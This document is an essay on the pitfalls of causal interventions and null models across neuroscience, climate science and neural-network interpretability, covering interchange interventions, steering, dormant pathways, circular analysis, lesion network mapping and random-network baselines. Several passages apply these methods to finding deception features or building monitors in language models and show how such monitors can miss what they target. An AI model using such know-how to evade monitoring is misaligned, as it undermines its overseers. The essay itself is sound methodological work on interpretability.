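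A lesion can only set a brain region's activity to zero, which is often a value the region never has in a healthy brain. Electrical stimulation can raise activity, but its effects spread. In *Cingulate microstimulation induces negative decision-making via reduced top-down influence*, stimulating one region of a primate's brain altered signals in a wider network before the animal's choices changed. The wider network may therefore have contributed to the change in choices. *Optogenetics* is more selective. Researchers give chosen neurons a light-sensitive protein and use light to excite or silence them.

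Neuroscientists often pick targets for intervention by looking for neurons whose activity tracks the behaviour. In *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions* (2024), Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues tested how well a unit's activity reveals its causal role. They removed many different combinations of units from a 36-unit artificial network trained to continue a chaotic signal.

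Removing one unit at a time would miss units that can replace each other, like brain regions that compensate for damage. The *Shapley value*, a measure from game theory, avoids this by adding the units in every possible order and averaging what each one contributes. If the output is 1 whenever A or B is active, whichever is added first contributes 1 and the other contributes 0, so each averages 0.5. Fakhar and colleagues estimated this value for every unit at every moment.

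One unit's activity stayed between −0.0003 and 0.007, yet the unit contributed considerably to the output. Other units had very similar activity but quite different contributions. The weights that connect units to the output partly explain this, because a large weight can magnify weak activity. The unit with the largest weight varied little in activity but a lot in contribution, while the unit with the smallest weight did the opposite.

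The choice of task may have exaggerated the result. Small changes grow in a chaotic system, so removing even a quiet unit could greatly alter the later signal. But the researchers found a similar mismatch in a second network that produced simple waves, so chaos can't be the whole explanation. They also cite work by Tremblay and colleagues, who decoded information about a task from regions of the macaque brain that had no causal role in it. The belief probe likewise decoded information from a transformer along directions that barely affected its output.

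### Which states can a brain reach?

Suppose the activity of two neurons always rises and falls together. A monkey could probably learn to steer a cursor that follows their sum, even if the experimenter reversed the cursor's direction. A cursor that follows the difference between them would be much harder to control, because the difference hardly ever changes.

Sadtler, Quick and colleagues (2014), in *Neural constraints on learning*, ran an experiment of this kind with two monkeys, using 85 to 91 signals from the motor cortex. Each day the researchers found ten directions that captured most of the variation the signals shared. The monkeys moved a cursor to one of eight targets through a computer that used a fixed rule to turn their neural activity into cursor movements. The researchers then changed the rule. Some new rules used the same ten directions but linked them to different movements,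 while others required patterns of activity outside those directions.

The monkeys regained good control in the 42 sessions with rules of the first kind, but their performance stayed poor in the 54 sessions that required new patterns. The two kinds of rule were equally disruptive at first and required similar changes in single neurons, so neither factor explains the result. A monkey seems largely unable to produce patterns outside its usual range within a few hours, though Sadtler and colleagues suggest that several days of practice might extend that range. An experimenter who forces such a pattern by stimulation is therefore testing a state that the brain would rarely, if ever, reach on its own.

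The order of states matters too. Pecchia's *The one-way paths of neural population activity* describes a later experiment in which Emily Oby, Alan Degenhart and colleagues challenged monkeys to run their natural sequences of neural activity backwards. The monkeys could not do it within one to two hours, even with visual feedback and the promise of a reward. University of Pittsburgh's *Neural Population Activity is a One-Way Highway* (2025) adds that they failed to move the activity sideways off its usual path. Copying activity from one moment into another can therefore create an unnatural sequence even when the activity at both moments is natural.

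### Pushing activity along a line

A *line attractor* is a row of states that can store a quantity. Activity anywhere on the line stays near its current position, and activity pushed off the line returns to it. In *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state* (2024), Vinograd, Nair and colleagues tested male mice for one in hypothalamic neurons that help control aggression.

The mice couldn't fight because the microscope required their heads to be fixed, so they watched other mice fight while the researchers recorded the neurons. A model fitted to these recordings found a slow direction along the supposed line and a fast direction across it. After removing the other mice, the researchers used light to excite five neurons at a time, choosing those that contributed most to one of the two directions. Each pulse lasted two seconds, with 20 seconds between pulses.

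| Neurons excited | What the activity did |
|---|---|
| Slow direction (8 mice) | Moved along the line, with later pulses adding to earlier ones until it levelled off after the third |
| Fast direction (7 mice) | Left the line, then returned to about the same position |
| Slow direction, then fast direction | Left the line, then returned to the new position, not the original one |
| Random neurons outside both groups | Did not move in either direction |

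These results are strong evidence because the model came from data recorded without stimulation and could have predicted the effects wrongly. The stimulation was fairly natural in strength, since it made the neurons about as active as they had been while the mice watched the fights. Activity also built up in slow-direction neurons that the light did not target. *Encoding of female mating dynamics by a hypothalamic line attractor* reports a similar experiment in female mice, in which activity returned to the nearest stable point on a line after researchers briefly silenced the neurons.

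Vinograd and colleagues partly tested whether different fine-grained changes have the same effect. Exciting one slow-direction neuron also raised activity in the others, and exciting five raised it more. But they did not compare different sets of neurons that had moved the activity to the same position on the line.

None of the stimulation visibly changed the mice's behaviour, so the experiment supports the claim that the variable has its own dynamics, but not the claim that it causes aggression. The name "affective state" (emotional state) depends on earlier work linking the position on the line to aggressive behaviour.

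### Swapping activations in a network

In an *interchange intervention*, researchers run an artificial network on a base input and a source input, then replace some of the activations from the base run with those from the source run. They check whether the output changes as their hypothesis predicts.

Suppose a small network adds three numbers, a, b and c, and the hypothesis is that it first computes the sum S = a + b. Its two hidden units are

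h₁ = 0.6S − 0.8c, h₂ = 0.8S + 0.6c,

and its output is 1.4h₂ − 0.2h₁, which equals S + c. Let the base be 1 + 2 + 4 and the source 5 + 3 + 1. If the hypothesis is right, giving the base the source's value of S should produce 8 + 4 = 12.

| Run | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | −1.4 | 4.8 | 7 |
| Source | 4.0 | 7.0 | 9 |
| Base with the source's unit 1 | 4.0 | 4.8 | 5.92 |
| Base with the source's unit 2 | −1.4 | 7.0 | 10.08 |
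| Base with the source's value along the direction (0.6, 0.8) | 1.6 | 8.8 | 12 |

Swapping either unit alone fails, even though the network computes S, because each unit mixes S with c. Only a swap along the right combination of units changes S without changing c. A researcher who tested only single units would wrongly reject the hypothesis.

#### Learning the direction

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced *distributed alignment search* to find such directions. It rotates the activations with a matrix R, replaces some of the rotated coordinates and rotates the result back:

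ĥ = R⁻¹[(I − D)R h_base + D R h_source].

Here I is the identity matrix and D selects the coordinates to replace. The hypothesised algorithm determines the correct output for each swap. Training adjusts R, but not the network, until the network's outputs match. The score is the share of swaps that give the predicted output. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) extends the method to learn how many coordinates a variable needs, and applies it to the language model Alpaca.

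In one test, a network decided whether two pairs of items were both matched or both unmatched. In another, a language model judged whether one sentence implied another that differed by a single word. The answer depends on whether one of the differing words implies the other, as "dog" implies "mammal". In both tasks, the method found directions where every swap gave the predicted output. Closer inspection showed that the first network had computed whether each pair matched and no longer kept the separate items in those directions. In the language model, however, the directions held the two words side by side rather than the relation between them.

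In the arithmetic task, a network that stores a and b separately and adds them only at the end would also output 12 if a researcher swapped both values together. Swapping a alone would reveal the separate storage, because it would change the problem to 5 + 2 + 4 and the output to 11, which is impossible if the activations contain only the sum. Similarly, a region of activations that seems to represent "this statement is a lie" might separately contain what the model takes to be true and what it is about to write, which a later layer compares.

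To test whether different states with the same coarse value have the same effect, the researcher should also take S = 8 from 2 + 6 and 8 + 0. Each source should give 12. If one doesn't, the swapped activations carry information beyond the sum.

#### Adding a vector

*Steering* adds a fixed vector v to the activations:

h′ = h + αv,

where α sets the strength. In the arithmetic network, adding 5 × (0.6, 0.8) raises S by 5 and has the same effect as the swap. But steering shifts a variable from wherever it happens to be, whereas a swap sets it to a chosen value. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, develop a theory that covers both kinds of intervention.

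Researchers often take v to be the difference between the average activations on two sets of prompts. Suppose S is 5 higher on average in one set of sums than in the other, and c happens to be 2 higher. Adding v then raises the output by 7 instead of 5, because v changes both variables. A vector made from honest and deceptive prompts has the same problem if the lies also tend to be longer than the honest answers.

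### A swap that works for the wrong reason

An intervention can give exactly the predicted output without changing the variable the network uses. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) found that swapping activations along some directions can turn on a *dormant pathway*, a part of the network that could affect the output but normally doesn't.

Suppose we add two units to the arithmetic network. Unit 3 always equals S, but nothing later in the network uses it. Unit 4 is zero on every input, but the network adds twice its value to the output. We then swap values along the direction halfway between these two units.

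Unit 3 is 5 higher in the source than in the base, and unit 4 is the same in both. The swap splits the difference evenly between the two units, so each rises by 2.5. The rise in unit 3 has no effect. The rise in unit 4 adds 5 to the output, which becomes 12, as the hypothesis predicts. The output matches the prediction for every base and source, so this direction scores 100%, just like the true one. Distributed alignment search looks for directions that produce the right outputs, so it could find either.

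Swapping the units separately reveals the problem. Replacing unit 3 alone leaves the output at 7 because the output doesn't depend on that unit. Replacing unit 4 alone also leaves it at 7, because unit 4 is zero in both runs. Recording unit 4's values on ordinary inputs would also show that it is never 2.5.

The direction does control the output, which may be enough for someone who only wants to change the network's behaviour. But this doesn't show how the network normally adds, and a monitor on unit 4 would never detect anything. Makelov and colleagues don't reject the method, but they argue that treating the direction as the network's own variable requires more evidence than a successful swap.

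### Unnatural activations

Ordinary swaps can cause a milder form of the same problem. Suppose the arithmetic network was trained only on sums with answers up to 10. The base and source, with answers of 7 and 9, are within that range, but the swapped state represents 8 + 4, whose answer is 12. This simple network still adds correctly, but a more complicated one might not.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves that swapping coordinates between natural states makes it hard to avoid creating states outside the natural range. Suppose the natural states fill a disc of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from the point (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc because it is 1.41 from the centre. With enough swaps, this happens whatever shape the natural states fill, except a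 box whose sides line up with the swapped coordinates.

In tests on real networks, vectors made from average differences, reconstructions from sparse autoencoders, and a version of distributed alignment search each moved the activations further from their natural distribution than ordinary variation would.

Some of these departures are harmless. For example, if W is the next layer's weight matrix and Wv = 0, adding v to the activations doesn't change what that layer computes. Other departures activate hidden pathways or change behaviour in ways that the experiment doesn't measure. Grant and colleagues stress that whether a departure is harmful depends on the claim being made. A departure that doesn't change the final output can still mislead someone studying the layers in between.

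As a partial remedy, they added a penalty when training the alignment to keep the changed activations close to natural ones. In a language model with seven billion parameters, this made the activations more natural without making the swaps less accurate. A modified version also helped swaps succeed on unfamiliar cases in small artificial tasks. They present the penalty as a first step. It treats harmless and harmful departures from natural activations alike, so it can't identify which ones affected an earlier result.

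Sutter and colleagues argue that a sufficiently flexible nonlinear map can match almost any algorithm to a network. A match found with a rotation is therefore better evidence than one found with a more flexible map, because the rotation is less likely to have created the match itself.

The nudged Atlantic had much the same fault as the network with a dormant unit. In both cases, the quantity the experimenter was watching had a reasonable value, but something outside it (the flow of heat in the first, unit 4 in the second) was in an unnatural state and produced some or all of the effect.

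However, interventions that stay close to natural states can't separate the effects of two variables that change together. The best solution is to look for rare natural cases in which the variables don't change together, like the rainy La Niña of 2011. For a language model, researchers can write prompts that produce the unusual combination and compare the model's behaviour on them with its behaviour after the swap. If no prompt produces the combination, they should limit their conclusion to what the network *can* do.

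### A checklist for an informative intervention

1. Name the variable and the effect, and write down the predicted result before intervening.
2. Set each coarse value in several ways that differ in fine detail, and check that they really give the same coarse value.
3. Decide in advance how much the effects may differ before the variable fails.
4. Compare the changed state with natural ones, including quantities that the coarse variable leaves out.
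5. Intervene on the parts separately as well as together. If only the combination has an effect, look for a dormant pathway or for parts that can replace each other.
6. Make equally large changes to random units or directions for comparison.
7. Raise and lower the variable by different amounts, since the two directions may not have opposite effects.
8. Measure outcomes besides the predicted one, and follow the system for many steps.
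9. Look for a natural case with the same combination of values, and check that it has the same effect.

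## Ruling out chance and artefacts of the method

A *null model* is data or a system constructed to lack the claimed structure. For example, an experimenter can change random directions in a network to see whether they alter its behaviour as much as the chosen direction does. Running the whole method on a null model shows what the method produces when that structure is absent.

Methods find nonexistent variables for several reasons. If researchers run enough tests, some will succeed by chance. If they pick a variable because it fits their data, it will also look good when they test it on the same data. And some methods give much the same output whatever the data, because the output depends mostly on a component that never changes.

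### A dead salmon and 8,064 tests

In 2009 Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A common analysis of the time found task-related activity in the salmon's brain.

The scanner divides the brain into small cubes called *voxels*, and the analysis tests each one separately. Bennett and colleagues tested 8,064 voxels and counted a voxel as active if chance would produce a response that strong less than once in 1,000 tests. Chance alone should then produce about 8,064 × 0.001 ≈ 8 active voxels. They found 16, several of them close together. Neighbouring voxels share noise, so false results often form clumps that look like a brain region.

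The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. To keep the chance of even one false positive below 5%, each voxel would need a p-value below 0.05/8,064, or about 0.000006. Once Bennett and colleagues corrected for the number of tests, no active voxels remained.

Bonferroni is stricter than necessary when neighbouring voxels have similar activity. A permutation test accounts for this similarity. Researchers shuffle which picture goes with which scan, repeat all the tests and record the strongest result anywhere in the brain. They do this many times, and accept a result from the unshuffled data only if it is stronger than the strongest result in at least 95% of the shuffles.

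Both corrections guard against even a single false positive. *Corrections for multiple comparisons in voxel-based lesion-symptom mapping* (2016) argues that this is the wrong aim for maps of brain damage, because nobody's interpretation of such a map depends on one voxel. The usual alternative is to limit the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of reported findings that are false. Testing 131,000 features of a sparse autoencoder for links to deception would give about 131 false positives at an uncorrected threshold of 0.001. The right choice of correction depends on how the results will be used. A researcher who wants candidates for further tests can accept a list in which a tenth are false, but someone who plans to build a monitor on one feature can't.

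### Choosing and testing on the same data

Suppose a researcher has 1,000 features that are pure noise and 100 prompts, half of them labelled "deceptive" at random. A typical feature will have a correlation of about 0.1 with the labels, positive or negative, but the strongest will reach about 0.34. If the researcher adds up the ten strongest features, reversing those with negative correlations, the total will have a correlation of about 0.7 with the labels. On new prompts, the same total will have an average correlation of zero.

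Neuroscientists call this mistake *circular analysis*. *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, 2009) examined 134 brain-scanning papers published in five leading journals in 2008 and found at least one such analysis in 42% of them.

Shuffling the labels exposes the mistake only if the researcher repeats the selection after every shuffle. If the researcher keeps the same ten features, the shuffled correlations will be near zero and 0.7 will look highly significant. Choosing ten new features after each shuffle gives about 0.7 again, so the original correlation is no stronger than chance would produce.

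Testing on held-out data is simpler, but the held-out data must differ from the first set in the ways that matter. If every lie in a collection of prompts mentions a city, a feature that responds to cities will pass as a deception feature on held-out prompts from the same collection. Prompts by another author on another subject would be a better test.

Researchers also choose how to clean the data, which model to fit and where to set thresholds. In *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*, Botvinik-Nezer, Holzmeister and colleagues (2020) gave 70 teams the same scans of 108 people making gambling decisions. Each team tested the same nine hypotheses, and no two teams used identical methods. The share of teams reporting a significant result was 84% for one hypothesis, about 6% for three others, and between 21% and 37% for the remaining five.

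The teams' brain maps were often more alike than their conclusions, so part of the disagreement came from where they set the threshold for a positive result. A single team that tried several analyses and published the one that worked would again be choosing its analysis and testing the result on the same data. Choosing the analysis in advance prevents this. Running every reasonable version and publishing all the results is better still, because it shows how much the conclusions depend on the choice of analysis.

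### Lesion network mapping

Even a highly significant result from new data can mislead if the method produces the same result whatever data it is given. Since January 2026, neuroscientists have debated whether *lesion network mapping* has this problem. They have used it in nearly 200 studies to look for the brain networks behind disorders such as addiction and depression.

Patients with the same disorder often have lesions in different places. Researchers use lesion network mapping to look for a network that connects those places. They use scans of about 1,000 healthy people to find which regions are normally active together with each lesion site, then average the results over the patients.

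Van den Heuvel, Libedinsky and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the methodological foundation of lesion network mapping*, reduce the procedure to a matrix multiplication. Let C be a table of the connection strengths between all pairs of regions in healthy brains. Let mₛ describe the lesion of patient s, with zeros for intact regions and equal shares that add up to 1 for damaged ones. For S patients, the map is

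m₁C + m₂C + … + m_S C.

Each term is a row of C or an average of several rows, so the patients' lesions determine only which rows the method adds up. If the lesions are scattered over the whole brain, the total approaches the sum of all the rows. That sum measures how strongly each region connects to the rest of a healthy brain, and it is the same for every disorder.

A simplified calculation shows how fast this happens. Suppose each region has its own average connection strength, and its connection to any particular lesion site varies around that average. Let the averages differ between regions with a standard deviation of 0.1, and let the variation between sites have a standard deviation of 0.2. If two disorders each have n patients with lesions in random places, the expected correlation between their maps is about

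0.1² / (0.1² + 0.2²/n).

This rises from 0.20 with one patient per disorder to 0.71 with ten and 0.86 with 25, so adding patients makes two disorders with nothing in common look more alike.

#### How similar are the maps?

Van den Heuvel and colleagues re-analysed 102 published maps and found that 78 significantly resembled the sum of all the rows. A map for the risk of post-traumatic stress disorder correlated at 0.73 with one for mental decline during brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease. For a map based on patients with a disturbed sense of controlling their own actions, they replaced the patients' lesions with randomly placed ones 1,000 times. The resulting maps had a median correlation of 0.84 with the original.

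One of their arguments is weaker than it looks. Nine general features of the healthy connections, including four groups of closely connected regions, explained 93% of the variance in the maps for which they had lesion data, and they conclude that the maps contain no substantive information beyond those features. But a disorder of vision and a disorder of movement could involve different groups, and different combinations of the same nine features could describe both maps well. The average absolute correlation between published maps was only 0.40, so the maps could still differ considerably.

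The comparison with random lesions is more damaging. Of the 78 maps with usable lesion data, 70 did not differ significantly from maps of random lesions, even without correcting for the number of regions tested.

#### The defence

Shan Siddiqi and Michael Fox, two leading users of the method, reply that they already test for *specificity* by comparing the lesions that cause one disorder with lesions that cause others. Both sets of lesions produce the general pattern, so any difference between the maps should come from the disorder. For example, *Lesion network mapping of focal injury-related aggression* compares its patients' lesions with 716 lesions from 22 other syndromes. *‘Overdue’ debate unfurls over neuroimaging method* (Askham, 2026) reports that Siddiqi and Fox re-analysed their data after the criticism and concluded that the results supported the method. Fox concedes that they had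 never published a clear guide to the necessary tests.

Van den Heuvel and colleagues consider the usual tests too easy to pass. They simulated groups of 50 lesions that overlapped to different degrees. With slight overlap, 64% of the groups passed both the sensitivity and specificity tests, and with slightly more overlap, 97% did. A pass may therefore show only that the lesions cluster in one part of the brain, which researchers could see without any data on connections.

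Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use a stricter null model in *Robust lesion network mapping reveals genuine symptom-specific networks*. They move each lesion to a random place, keeping the lesions' sizes, shapes and amount of overlap, and repeat this 10,000 times. A region passes only if more of the real lesions connect to it than random placement would explain, so well-connected regions need connections from more lesions to pass.

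| Source of the lesions | Number | Regions that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Visual problems | 40 | Visual cortex and a relay for signals from the eyes |
| Amnesia | 43 | Hippocampus and cingulate cortex |
| Stuttering | 20 | Putamen, a region deep in the brain |
| Migraine | 11 | None |
| Mixture of ten disorders | 100 | None |
| Artificial lesions in random places | 100 | None |

The two bottom rows show that the test rejects maps when there is nothing specific to find. The migraine result is harder to interpret, because 11 sites may be too few to detect a real network. The vision result is the least surprising, since damage that impairs vision is often in the visual system.

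Cui and colleagues used a second null model to compare two related symptoms. Some patients with brain damage don't realise that they are paralysed, and others don't realise that they have lost their sight. The researchers removed what the two symptoms' maps had in common, then shuffled which lesions belonged to which symptom. The differences that passed this test were mainly in the motor system for the first group and the visual system for the second.

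Some maps therefore seem to contain real information about a disorder, but a map published without such a test may show little more than how a healthy brain is connected. The most useful test would be whether a map helps predict new patients' symptoms, and the evidence on this is mixed. Askham mentions a 2020 study in which the method failed to predict problems after a stroke. In The Transmitter's *Methodological flaw may upend network mapping tool*, Aaron Boes, who helped develop the method, says his laboratory often finds that the method improves predictions. At least seven clinical trials already rely on such maps.

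The same mistake would be easy to make when studying a language model. A researcher might take the features that respond to lies, find the other features that are usually active with them, and call the result the model's deception network. If a few features are active alongside almost every other feature, the networks for cooking and grammar would look much the same. Running the procedure on unrelated concepts like these takes little effort and would expose the problem.

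### An oscillation in the Atlantic

The surface of the North Atlantic was unusually warm in the mid-20th century, cool in the 1970s and 1980s, and warm again from the late 1990s. In 2000 the climate scientist Michael Mann named this pattern the *Atlantic Multidecadal Oscillation*. Many scientists thought the climate system produced this 40-to-60-year cycle by itself. Mann later attributed it mainly to outside influences such as greenhouse gases, sulphate pollution and volcanic eruptions.

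The usual index averages the temperature of the North Atlantic's surface and subtracts a straight-line trend. This can create a false cycle if the outside influences do not change steadily. Suppose an ocean has no cycle of its own, but outside influences warm it by 0.3 °C from 1910 to 1940, cool it by 0.1 °C from 1940 to 1975, when pollution blocks more sunlight, and then warm it by 0.5 °C by 2010. A straight line from start to finish rises by 0.07 °C per decade. Subtracting that line makes the ocean seem 0.09 °C too warm in 1940 and about 0.26 °C too cool in 1975.

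The right null model for checking for this mistake is a climate simulation in which the outside influences stay constant. Mann, Steinman and Miller (2020), in *Absence of internal multidecadal and interdecadal oscillations in climate model simulations*, looked for slow cycles in such simulations from many climate models. El Niño stood out from the noise, but no slower cycle consistently did. Observed global temperatures show a peak at a period of about 40 to 50 years, which they attribute to the combined effects of human and natural influences.

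That did not explain why tree rings and other natural records show slow swings in the centuries before industrial pollution. In *Multidecadal climate oscillations during the past millennium driven by volcanic forcing* (2021), Mann, Steinman and colleagues compared simulations of the last thousand years with and without volcanic eruptions and other outside influences. They traced the swings to the eruptions, which by chance tended to come roughly 50 to 70 years apart. Mann then concluded that there was no compelling evidence for an internal cycle.

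Rong Zhang and colleagues (2019) disagree in *A Review of the Role of the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation in Atlantic Multidecadal Variability and Associated Climate Impacts*. They argue that slow changes in the ocean's circulation are a crucial driver of the pattern. In earlier work, Zhang and others had found that a prominent simulation driven by pollution did not match the observed changes in the ocean's salinity and heat content. Mann's evidence also depends on the climate models, and if they make the ocean's circulation too steady, the absence of a cycle in simulations is weak evidence about the real Atlantic.

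Mann's case against a regular internal cycle is fairly strong, but it doesn't rule out other kinds of slow internal change. In Hasselmann's model, for instance, random weather produces slow swings in ocean temperature without a cycle.

A language model's main outside influence is its input text. A feature that rises and falls during a conversation may only reflect changes in the user's words, and an untrained network given the same conversation might show a similar pattern.

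### Networks with random weights

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses "dead salmon" for any case in which a full analysis returns an explanation from a system known to contain no relevant mechanism. Its simplest example is the language model BERT with random weights, run on 300 sentences from film reviews. Some principal components of its activations correlated with whether a review was positive, and a probe predicted this better than chance.

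Correcting for the number of tests should remove the weak correlations, but the probe's success has another cause. A random network still gives each word its own list of numbers, so the average over a sentence carries information about which words it contains. A probe with hundreds of adjustable weights can learn from this information that the numbers for "awful" go with negative reviews.

The paper collects similar findings about other methods. Adebayo and colleagues studied *saliency maps*, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a network, and found that the maps can look plausible even for networks with randomised weights. Heap and colleagues found apparently interpretable sparse autoencoder features in random transformers. Méloux and colleagues searched small networks exhaustively and found many incompatible explanations of the same behaviour, including for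 random networks. The paper also cites Sutter and colleagues' proof about matching networks to algorithms.

#### Testing against random networks

The proposed test runs the same method on the trained network and on B random ones. If k of the random networks score at least as well as the trained one, the p-value is

p = (k + 1) / (B + 1).

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies this test to three kinds of probe, with 100 random networks for each.

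| What the probe predicts | Trained network | Compared with a simple baseline | Compared with random networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a film review is positive | BERT | Every layer is better | No layer is significantly better |
| Whether a word is a noun, verb and so on | BERT | Best in the middle layers | Only the middle layers are better |
| Latitude and longitude of a named place | Pythia 160M | Better even before the first layer | The final layers are better |

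For the places, the random networks kept the trained model's *embeddings*, the lists of numbers that represent words before the first layer. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in location, and random layers reduced this to about 38%. This comparison measures what the trained layers add. Randomizing the embeddings as well would have measured how much the whole network learned.

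A layer that fails the test may still contain the information. The paper explains that much of the information about nouns and verbs is already present in the embeddings and survives random layers. It suggests a task that a probe cannot solve from the words alone. For deception, researchers could use the same sentence in two contexts, one that makes it true and one that makes it a lie. If the activations for that sentence contain no information about the context, a probe that reads only those activations cannot tell the true statement from the lie.

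The paper also points out that 20 random networks can give a p-value as low as 1/21, just below 0.05, which is enough for a single planned test. But a researcher who tests all 12 layers of BERT and applies the Bonferroni correction needs p below 0.05/12. That takes at least 240 random networks, so no layer could pass with only 100.

#### Explanations as estimates

Beating a random network is a low bar, as the paper acknowledges. Its larger proposal is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, like the estimated effect of a drug. Researchers would first state which questions the explanation should answer, which kinds of explanation they will consider, and how they will measure error. The score of an explanation e is then

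L(e) = average error of e's answers over all the questions.

Researchers use a probe to ask which label goes with an unchanged set of activations, and an interchange intervention to ask what the network would do after a swap. They would report the error of the best explanation, how much the result varies with the data and settings, which null models the explanation beat, and whether other explanations do equally well.

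The last point matters because null models can't show which of two explanations is right when both fit. In the paper's example, units A and B each copy an input that is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. Switching off either unit alone leaves the output unchanged, so "A produces the output" and "B produces the output" both fit perfectly. More data of the same kind won't help, and neither will a preference for the simpler explanation.

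Testing a different intervention does help. When the input is 0, setting A to 1 changes the output to 1, which rules out "B does it" because that explanation predicts 0. Setting B to 1 rules out "A does it" in the same way, leaving only the explanation that includes both units. In a large network, researchers don't know in advance which interventions will separate the explanations, and the proposal gives them no general way to find out. It does require them to report all the explanations that fit, which is more honest than reporting only the one their method happened to find.

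### Choosing a null model

Each null model removes something different, so researchers have to match it to the mistake they are worried about.

| Possible mistake | Null model or check | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Some of many tests succeeded by chance | Shuffle the data and repeat every test | The strongest shuffled result is as strong as the real one |
| Researchers chose and tested the variable on the same data | Held-out data from a different source | The result shrinks or disappears |
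| The probe found information that was already in the text | Random weights | The probe does as well on a random network |
| The probe memorised particular words | Give each word a random label and keep it the same throughout | The probe predicts the random labels well |
| The method gives the same answer for every concept | Irrelevant concepts, or lesions in random places | The new maps or directions resemble the original |
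| An outside influence caused the pattern | Hold the outside influence constant | The pattern disappears |

Some null models leave intact the structure that a claim depends on. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests rotating a layer's activations at random, which takes very little compute. This is a good test of a claim about single units, because rotation mixes them. But it usually doesn't test a linear probe, because retraining can rotate the probe's weights to match, and the probe then scores just as well as before.

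Some null models remove too much of the data's structure. *Null models in network neuroscience* describes a range from liberal null models, which preserve few properties of the real network, to conservative ones, which preserve many. Shuffling the El Niño maps in time was a liberal choice because it also removed the seasons. Moving lesions while preserving their overlap is more conservative, so a map that passes this test is harder to dismiss as chance or an artefact. A null model can also be too conservative. If researchers compared one set of lies with another that differed only in wording, a real deception feature would respond equally to both and would seem to fail the test.

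## Trying the methods on systems whose answer is known

Null models show what a method outputs when there is no structure to find. Researchers also need to check whether the method finds real structure, which is best done on a system they already understand completely.

### A microprocessor treated as a brain

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) studies the MOS 6502, the chip that ran the Apple I computer and an early Atari games console. Engineers had photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors (tiny switches) are connected. A simulation built from that wiring gives the state of every transistor at every moment.

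Any computer science student can learn how the chip works. It reads an instruction from memory, decodes it, and moves or combines numbers held in a few small stores called *registers*. It adds numbers with a circuit of one-bit adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Jonas and Kording treated three games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) as the chip's behaviours and analysed the recordings with standard tools from neuroscience.

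| Tool | What it found | What is known about the chip |
|---|---|---|
| Disabling one transistor at a time | 186 transistors that only one game needs | No transistor is specialised for a game |
| Relating each transistor's activity to the picture | Some respond strongly to the brightness of the latest pixel | The five examples shown have no direct role in setting it |
| Averaging activity within regions | Rhythms that differ from region to region | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
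| Testing whether one region's past helps to predict another's future | In Pitfall, no influence of the accumulator (the main register) on the other registers | The accumulator does influence them |
| Reducing all the activity to six components | Components that follow the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing | Both signals are real but explain little of how the chip computes |

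In the first test, they forced each transistor to stay on and checked whether each of three games still drew its first picture. This made no difference for 1,565 transistors, but for another 1,560 it stopped all three games. A further 186 each mattered to only one game. Each of these does some simple job, such as helping to add two bits, which that game happened to need as it started up, so it would be wrong to call one a "Donkey Kong transistor".

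The failure came from choosing too broad an effect. Dirty data can't explain it, because these interventions were cleaner than anything possible in a brain. Drawing a picture takes a huge number of operations, and a single broken part can stop it in many unrelated ways. Jonas and Kording think they would have learned much more from lesions if they had controlled the program, for example by making the chip repeat one arithmetic operation. They also think it would have helped to know that processors contain adders, because they could then have looked for one. A similar mistake is easy to make with a language model. A unit whose removal stops the model from lying on a set of prompts might do something as general as keeping track of who is speaking.

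*Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* raises another problem with disabling parts one at a time. Damage to one part can change activity in distant parts, so even disabling every part in turn may not isolate what each contributes.

#### Is the comparison fair?

When Jonas presented the work at a workshop, some neuroscientists said they had long thought the same, and others accused the pair of attacking a straw man. In Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski calls the comparison "provocative, but misleading". Brains evolved, they don't always respond the same way to the same situation, and they have spare circuits that can take over from damaged ones. A chip can run any program, whereas in a brain "the software is the hardware".

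Variability and spare circuits are weak objections, because both should make a brain harder than a chip to analyse with these tools. The objection about software is stronger. The 6502's wiring contains nothing specific to Donkey Kong, so studying its transistors while it ran that one game could not have found a part devoted to that game. A brain's wiring changes with what the animal learns, so lesions have a better chance of finding something specific there. Artificial networks are like brains in this respect, because training stores what they learn in their connections.

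Michael Lewicki, who works on neural processing, objects in Communications of the ACM that one failed attempt doesn't show that a whole field would fail after decades of developing specialised tools and theories. He is right, but Jonas and Kording draw a narrower conclusion, that neuroscientists could understand a microprocessor but not with their current approaches. Their study supports this for the tools they tried, which they describe as classic ones used naively. It doesn't test methods that group states by their effects or methods that compare a whole explanation with the system.

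### Planted climate patterns

Because nobody has a complete map of the climate's causal links, *A spatiotemporal stochastic climate model for benchmarking causal discovery methods for teleconnections* (Tibau Alberdi, Reimers and colleagues, 2022) introduces an artificial climate whose links are known. (*Teleconnections* are links between the climates of distant places.) Hickman's team tested PICABU on this simulator, called SAVAR. It averages the values on a grid into a few large patterns, lets each pattern influence the later values of others by fixed rules, and spreads the results back over the grid with random noise.

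A user could, for example, simulate a Pacific pattern that raises an Indian Ocean pattern two steps later, with no influence in the other direction. The method under test receives only the grid values. The user then checks whether it recovers the two patterns and counts the links it gets right, misses or wrongly adds. Because the user knows the true answer, a wrong one counts as wrong even if an expert sees something familiar in it.

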